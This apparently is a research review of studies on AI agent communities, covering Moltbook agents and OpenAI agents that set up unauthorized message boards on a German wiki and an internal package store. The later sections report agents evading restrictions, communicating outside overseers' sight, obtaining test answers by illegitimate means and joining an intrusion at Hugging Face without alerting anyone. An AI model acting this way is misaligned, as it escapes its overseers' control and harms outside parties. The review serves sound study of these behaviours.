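| About 1 March | New checklist: answer replies first, upvote what you enjoy, don't post just because time has passed | Daily posts fell by 48%; authors took part in 12.7% of threads, down from 13.1% |

They conclude that hard limits work and that agents ignore soft advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. The general advice "Upvote good posts" had little effect. After the new checklist made upvoting a step, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

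The evidence for this rule is mixed. Crypto posts in "general" fell by 83% after the ban, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. By those figures, all other posts fell by about 79%, so most of the drop had little to do with the ban. The limits on new agents can't explain the whole drop in their activity either. The rules still allowed 20 comments on the first day, but new agents averaged only 0.4 actions other than posting. The flood of token posts began the next day, and many of the newcomers may have joined only to post tokens.

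The March checklist doesn't fit the rule well. Its advice not to post without a reason wasn't a hard limit, but posting still fell by almost half. The checklist also made answering replies the first priority, but authors were no more likely to answer them, though the data cover only four days after the change.

Still, posting sometimes rose or fell sharply soon after the site edited its files. When an agent comments because it is following a checklist, the timing of the comment is weak evidence that the agent has its own goal.

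### Whether votes change what agents write

The widely repeated finding that votes and comments leave agents unchanged comes from Li, Li and Zhou's *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). They define socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway. They used embeddings to measure what posts were about. Posts on similar subjects have embeddings that point in similar directions, and averaging the embeddings of a set of posts gives its rough centre.

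If an agent writes about debugging and poetry but only its debugging posts get upvotes, an agent that responds to votes should start writing more about debugging. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports that researchers looked for such shifts towards successful posts in data that included about 290,000 posts by nearly 39,000 agents. They couldn't distinguish what they found from random noise. Agents' later posts also didn't become more similar to posts they had commented on.

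This measure can detect a change of subject, but it could easily miss other responses to votes. An agent selling a coin might post more often, choose a busier hour, or replace a joke with a price chart while still posting about the coin. The agents also had little to respond to, since more than half the posts in the larger dataset used by Zerhoudi and colleagues got no upvotes.

Feng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that agents "respond strongly to social rewards". For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. They treat a share above half as a sign that the upvotes led the agent to post more. The average share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking.

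Chance alone would produce much of this difference. If an agent has ten posts and the most upvoted one is equally likely to be any of them, on average 45% of its posts come after that one. For an agent with two posts, the average is 25%. Agents with less karma would therefore have lower shares if they posted less. Chance doesn't explain the 60%, but earlier posts had longer to collect votes, so an agent's most upvoted post would tend to come early even if votes had no effect on the agent.

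Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of the 9,214 agents they checked wrote posts that matched their profiles less closely after their most upvoted post. However, this match was already declining over the agents' first week, so it would probably have been lower after almost any post.

One study measured what agents wrote about and the other measured how much they posted, so their findings conflict less than their conclusions do. To isolate the effect of votes, researchers could upvote a random half of new Moltbook posts and see whether the agents that wrote them then posted more or stayed on the same subject. Muchnik and colleagues gave upvotes at random in a 2013 study of people, which Zerhoudi and colleagues cite, and found that a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

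One finding in *MoltNet* does show agents reacting to events around them. In communities that had nothing to do with tokens, agents wrote 886 distinct posts discussing the flood of token posts. About a third of these were complaints, including one about "zero actual conversations". Among the communities that discussed the flood, agents complained in 21 of the 30 that had received token posts and 30 of the 60 that hadn't. The complaints may have been meant to discourage the flood, but Feng and colleagues didn't test whether they reduced it.

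### Why human-like patterns don't show a purpose

Activity on Moltbook resembles activity on human sites in several ways. De Marzo and colleagues found that most posts get few comments while a few get thousands. A ten-hour-old post gets new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter. Unlike on Reddit, where upvotes rise in proportion to comments, Moltbook posts with ten times as many comments have only about six times as many upvotes.

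Attention is also very unequal. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents receive nearly half of all incoming interactions. The researchers shuffled the links at random while keeping each agent's number of links the same, and the real network differed from the shuffled ones on several measures. So activity levels alone don't explain the structure, but the site's ranking of posts could, even if no agent seeks influence.

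These patterns appear in the activity of people, who have purposes, but they can also arise without a purpose, as in the copying model that De Marzo and colleagues built for the German wiki. Each newcomer in the model opens a new page with a probability of 0.26, and otherwise randomly picks one of the last 100 lines in the list of recent edits. Writing on a page puts it back at the top of the list, which makes the next newcomer more likely to pick it. In the model, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki.

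The real agents had a goal, which was to pass a timed test, so agents can produce the same distribution with or without a goal.

### Planted questions

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents on Moltbook would help if asked clearly, which counting comments can't show. The researchers ran accounts that looked like ordinary agents, posted tasks with known answers, and waited for replies.

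The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that leading models mostly failed at the time. Agents left no comments on 98.4% of them. Of the 35 that got comments, four had a comment with the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, answered seven of those 35 correctly.

The next set of posts tested primary-school arithmetic instead of hard reasoning. One account asked a question, such as how many points a basketball player scored over four years, and others gave the necessary facts in separate comments. Agents ignored 93 of the 103 posts. On the other ten, 12 comments attempted an answer and 11 were correct, so these agents could combine what others had written but rarely tried.

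The simplest task was to continue a count by reading the last number and posting the next. Of 50 posts with this task, 35 got no response. The other 15 drew 17 comments, only six of which continued the count correctly.

Some of this silence has nothing to do with the tasks. About 60% of ordinary posts got no comments in the data used by Zerhoudi and colleagues, so 70% for the counting posts isn't far from normal. They also found that an author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post got a response, and accounts created for an experiment may have had little karma. But 98.4% is much higher than normal, and low karma might not explain the whole difference.

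The experiment tested how agents respond to requests more than how they make them. The planted accounts offered nothing in return for an answer and, by design, didn't steer the discussion. An agent that badly needed the answer might have mentioned likely helpers by name, asked again the next day, or offered a favour. The results suggest that a plain request to strangers on Moltbook usually gets nothing, so an agent with a goal would have good reason to try something else.

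### Gossip that goes unchallenged

Gossip could serve a sender's interests without a direct request, for example by damaging a rival's reputation. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, researchers at National Taiwan University compared Moltbook with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board used by people. They defined gossip as judging a specific person or agent who isn't in the conversation, and had Claude Sonnet apply this definition to 1,500 random posts from each site.

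It found gossip in 35.4% of the human posts and 2.5% of the agents'. Token posts made up more than half of the Moltbook sample, and without them the agents' rate was 5.8%. Much of the human gossip was about celebrities and politicians, and leaving out human celebrities on both sites reduced the rates to 13.8% for people and 5.3% for agents. About two-thirds of the agents' gossip was about other agents, though this is based on only 37 posts.

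The replies differed more. Somebody challenged the original judgement in 65.1% of the human threads, but in 21.3% of the agent threads that had a relevant reply. When the first reply agreed, nobody disagreed later in 83.6% of agent threads, compared with 44.7% of human ones. Claude models also coded the replies, and people who checked a sample found errors. After correcting for these, the researchers still found that challenges were 1.5 to 3.6 times as common in human threads as in agent threads. The agent figures come from 61 threads, and most of the human gossip about peers was about romantic partners. People may argue more readily about partners than about software agents.

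Agreement in a thread is compatible with the finding that agents on Moltbook don't influence one another, because an agent can agree with an accusation in one comment and then carry on posting exactly as before. The gossip study didn't follow what happened to the targets, so it can't show whether they lost votes, followers or help from other agents because of the gossip.

### When little depends on a post

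The Moltbook studies are reasonable evidence that large numbers of agents, left to talk, will not start campaigning for aims of their own. We would expect a campaigning agent to return to its threads and adjust its approach, and few agents seem to have done either. But these studies are weak evidence about what agents do when a message could help them, because, as Zerhoudi and colleagues note, agents got no reward for taking part in Moltbook. In the experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues, where each agent had a score to improve, GPT-6.1 Sol posted far more when its peers' data could help.

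The token posts are a partial exception, because the tokens might have been worth something. The Decoder reports that Li, Li and Zhou took the spread of these posts as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when incentives depend on interaction. They may be right, but thousands of owners giving their agents the same instruction would produce the same surge in posts.

None of these datasets records goals that agents pursued outside Moltbook. They contain posts, comments, votes and profiles, but not owners' instructions, private messages, sales or software installations. Suppose an owner tells an agent to find users for a new tool, and the agent leaves a link under 500 posts. Nobody replies or upvotes, but three other owners install the tool. The agent would fail almost every test in *Form Without Function* even though it made progress on its assigned goal.

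Agents seem to commonly use links for promotion. Nearly half of the 971,325 links in the data used by Zerhoudi and colleagues led to one site, clawhub.ai, and agents put 80% of all links in comments. The researchers reasonably treat this as spam that brings in no outside knowledge, but spam usually has a purpose for its sender. Measuring its success would require records of what visitors did after they clicked.

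Some cryptocurrency records are public, so researchers can compare them with agents' posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 different Ethereum addresses in posts and comments, and 3,529 of them had been used in at least one transaction. This doesn't show that the posts were moving money. When the researchers checked a random sample, several of the transactions had taken place long before the posts appeared, so the posts can't have caused them.

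## Message boards that agents improvised while working on tasks

In 2026, OpenAI agents improvised two message boards, one on a German wiki and one inside the company's own package store. Unlike agents on Moltbook, who had little to gain from posting, these agents had hard tasks to finish and could use one another's help. Much of what they wrote helped them get around their restrictions, and their messages on the internal board led to an intrusion at another company, Hugging Face.

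Simon, who studied disaster communication before he studied AI, compares the agents to people whose phone networks have failed. Such people gather on whatever channel still works and work out names, rules and roles there. He argues that the agents did the same, so "message board" is too weak a term for what they built.

### Timed questions and impossible tasks

DseWiki, the German wiki, was 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the report by the researchers who found the activity, the agents were looking up facts on the web in timed rounds, usually five. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of over 43 minutes before the next, which it did not know in advance. Some agents reached a question before others, so an answer they posted could save the others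 the search.

The agents began on 24 May by posting lists of useful links. They started writing to one another on 16 June and mostly stopped on 22 June. Counts of their edits range from about 15,000 to 18,000, probably because some counts include related wikis. The agents used about 3,700 self-chosen names for these edits.

The agents on the internal board were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must retrieve a hidden answer by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. In perhaps 30–40% of the programs, the specified flaw can't be used to retrieve the answer. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*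 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Agents had already built a board on the package store before this one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the earliest note to 12 May, when an agent in training asked others for a missing file. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July after an outage, which wiped the messages, and agents had a new board running within days. Their use of boards therefore didn't depend on a single chance discovery.

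### What agents used the messages for

| Use | German wiki | Internal board |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for help | Requests for answers and news of later rounds | Questions about stuck tasks |
| Pooling results | Answers and timings from earlier rounds | Findings, tools and files |
| Assigning work | Not documented | Hundreds of assignments from one coordinator |
| Claiming ownership | Not documented | Named owners of shared files and projects |
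| Calling a halt | Not documented | Messages marked HOLD, STOP or VETO |
| Keeping information for later readers | Backup pages | Notes passed to agents with more time left |

Wijk and colleagues sorted the internal board's messages by type. Between 7 and 13 July, agents posted 37,386 messages sharing information or ideas, 19,261 questions or requests, 6,716 results and 3,810 messages coordinating work. They addressed 24,778 messages to a particular agent. Questions were very common on the first evening, and shared information dominated later. Agents may have looked for help at first and had more to offer later.

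On the wiki, the clearest sign that an agent was planning for future readers is a message from 19 June. A moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and the agent told future readers that if its page vanished, they should try another whose name began with "ZZZ".

Agents rarely kept a page going after the moderator deleted it. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) reports 62 edits that recreated a deleted page, in data that record 5,217 deletions. That count excludes backups under new names, but activity on a page also fell sharply after a deletion.

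### A coordinator and some house rules

Agents on the internal board often named themselves after their tasks. The one that posted the first request called itself PHASEONE10841. Ten hours later, a new agent with the same task introduced itself as PHASEONE[big], asked for the founder's notes, and said it had a large budget left. The founder reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and sent the notes.

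PHASEONE[big] then organised much of the board's work. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Simon calls this a temporary hierarchy, since the coordinator could not enforce orders.

Such a leader is unusual even where agents are allowed to talk. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) studied teams with a forum and found that a single agent rarely took the lead. In Qwen3.8-27B teams, the agent with the best score received 17.5% of the agreements and 17.5% of the rejections, so the other agents did not defer to the top scorer. PHASEONE[big] had the founder's notes and plenty of time, which may have mattered more than a high score.

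The rules for shared work worked only some of the time. In one case, a file that a team needed had disappeared and its owner wasn't responding. Another member had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and took their silence as consent. Agents also overwrote one another's work despite a HOLD, and one complained that others had "ignored our pause requests".

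Conventions spread partly because they were useful. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list of messages too crowded and invented the mailbox again, apparently without having seen the first one. Other agents did write to this one. An agent that came across a later mailbox copied the idea because a short list would be easier to read than the whole board.

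Anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. Some recipients checked the signatures, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking.

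Agents can coordinate through a message board without trying to evade anyone. The board was permitted in the experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues. One agent proposed which inputs of a hidden function affected each other, two others built models of the effect, and another combined their work with pooled data in its own answer.

### Agents that took risks for others, and agents that refused

Some agents on the internal board ran experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from them. One set up a script whose output it would never see and reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that "it would be altruistic". Simon lists no similar case on the wiki, but Murtuza says the wiki's investigators describe an agent that gave up some of its performance to help a peer that had fallen behind.

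The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds. PHASEONE[big] had other agents recruit volunteers with little budget left, and many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves. One with a very large budget left hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." By contrast, the agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt because of the risk to its task. Researchers could test for altruism by comparing how often agents volunteered when they thought they could still pass and when they thought they couldn't.

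The recruiters' messages may well be strategic. A recruiter chose a recipient with little to lose, argued that the result would "save hundreds", and pressed a reluctant agent to keep its promise. That agent had asked for two more hours but apparently went ahead.

Helping the group may also have become a goal in itself. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for whatever might be useful to the collective. That would be an emergent goal, but a trained habit of helping teammates would explain much of the agents' helpfulness. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training.

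More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the intrusion took part in it. One declined because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether to email a stranger for access to some data, but didn't send the email after a peer vetoed the idea as social engineering. Three to six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

### How well the two cases answer the five questions

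The internal board provides some of the best evidence from any agent community that agents use messages to pursue goals. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them, so authorship is rarely in doubt. The test's instructions specify the goal, so there is no need to infer it from the messages. In response to messages, agents also answered one another, adjusted their plans and took up assignments.

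Agents also used the board more when their need was greater. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This comparison is close to a control run, but agents with unsolvable tasks probably searched for longer, which gave them more time to find the board.

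The researchers had only the wiki's public text. The agents' goal is fairly clear from their posts about rounds and timers, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare a post with the reasoning behind it. The number of names also doesn't reliably show how many agents took part, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

Such a record can easily mislead. Murtuza's first test for coordination found a strong effect only because he had already removed every pair of edits by the same agent. The corrected test found that edits close together in time tended to come from the same agent. That doesn't rule out cooperation, since an agent could read an answer and leave without making an edit. He also classed 4,320 edits, 31.6% of the total, as passing on information, based on words such as "relay" and "timer". Those words indicate an edit's topic but don't establish whether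 anyone used the information in it.

The main problem with the evidence about the internal board is who selected and read it. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could redact the report. According to Simon, OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and required investigators to paraphrase the rest. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes critics who doubt that a review on those terms could be independent.

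The investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents on the board. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so they warned that coordination might be overstated. For instance, it reported that 97 of 100 agents joined the intrusion at least partly to learn about the test's grader, while 21 wanted to help peers. The investigators didn't have time to carefully check the motives it assigned.

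About 95% of the agents on the board were copies of one research model. Because they shared the same training, a thousand of them behaving alike is closer to one observation than to a thousand. Simon similarly points out that the two cases are not independent replications, since they come from the same company.

The agents were also wrong about how to pass. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Most agents already had the correct answer by illegitimate means and could have submitted it, so days of joint effort didn't improve their scores. Simon observes that agents kept confirming the belief to one another although none of them had seen the check happen, much as Village agents did with o3's contact list. Signing messages couldn't correct the mistake, because a signature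 only verifies who made a claim. The agents were still using messages to pursue a goal, which was to pass the check they expected.

Simon suggests that agents coordinate seriously when they share a pressing task, which Moltbook didn't give them. He also cites a counterexample, the Silo-Bench benchmark, in which agents had to combine information to succeed. They communicated actively but often failed to reach a correct joint answer, and groups of fifty or more never solved the hardest tasks. A pressing task may lead agents to write to one another without making them good at using what they read.

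### Searching for other boards

After the wiki report appeared on 4 September, volunteers began looking for similar traces elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed six investigations in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. One researcher counted 18 further sites, and the group behind the wiki report counted 23. The reporters couldn't verify every claim, but all the investigators they spoke to put the number above ten.

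Researchers mostly found small amounts of activity. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a single task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that a volunteer group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, usually with a handful of posts each. The volunteers hadn't linked most of these sites to any company.

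Several clues point to OpenAI as the source of the agents on the German wiki. About half the names suggested a connection with the company, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) adds that 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither clue would be enough alone, because anyone can choose a name and many companies rent Azure servers, but OpenAI later acknowledged the incident.

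Attribution is harder elsewhere. Investigators looked for text, usernames or obscure questions that also appeared on the wiki. A long identical string posted in the same week is good evidence of a link. A similar name is weaker evidence because agents on the wiki copied names from one another, and a question about public statistics could come from another company's test. These searches find only agents that resemble those already known. They could have missed messages from agents with different tasks and habits, so the counts can't show how common such boards are.
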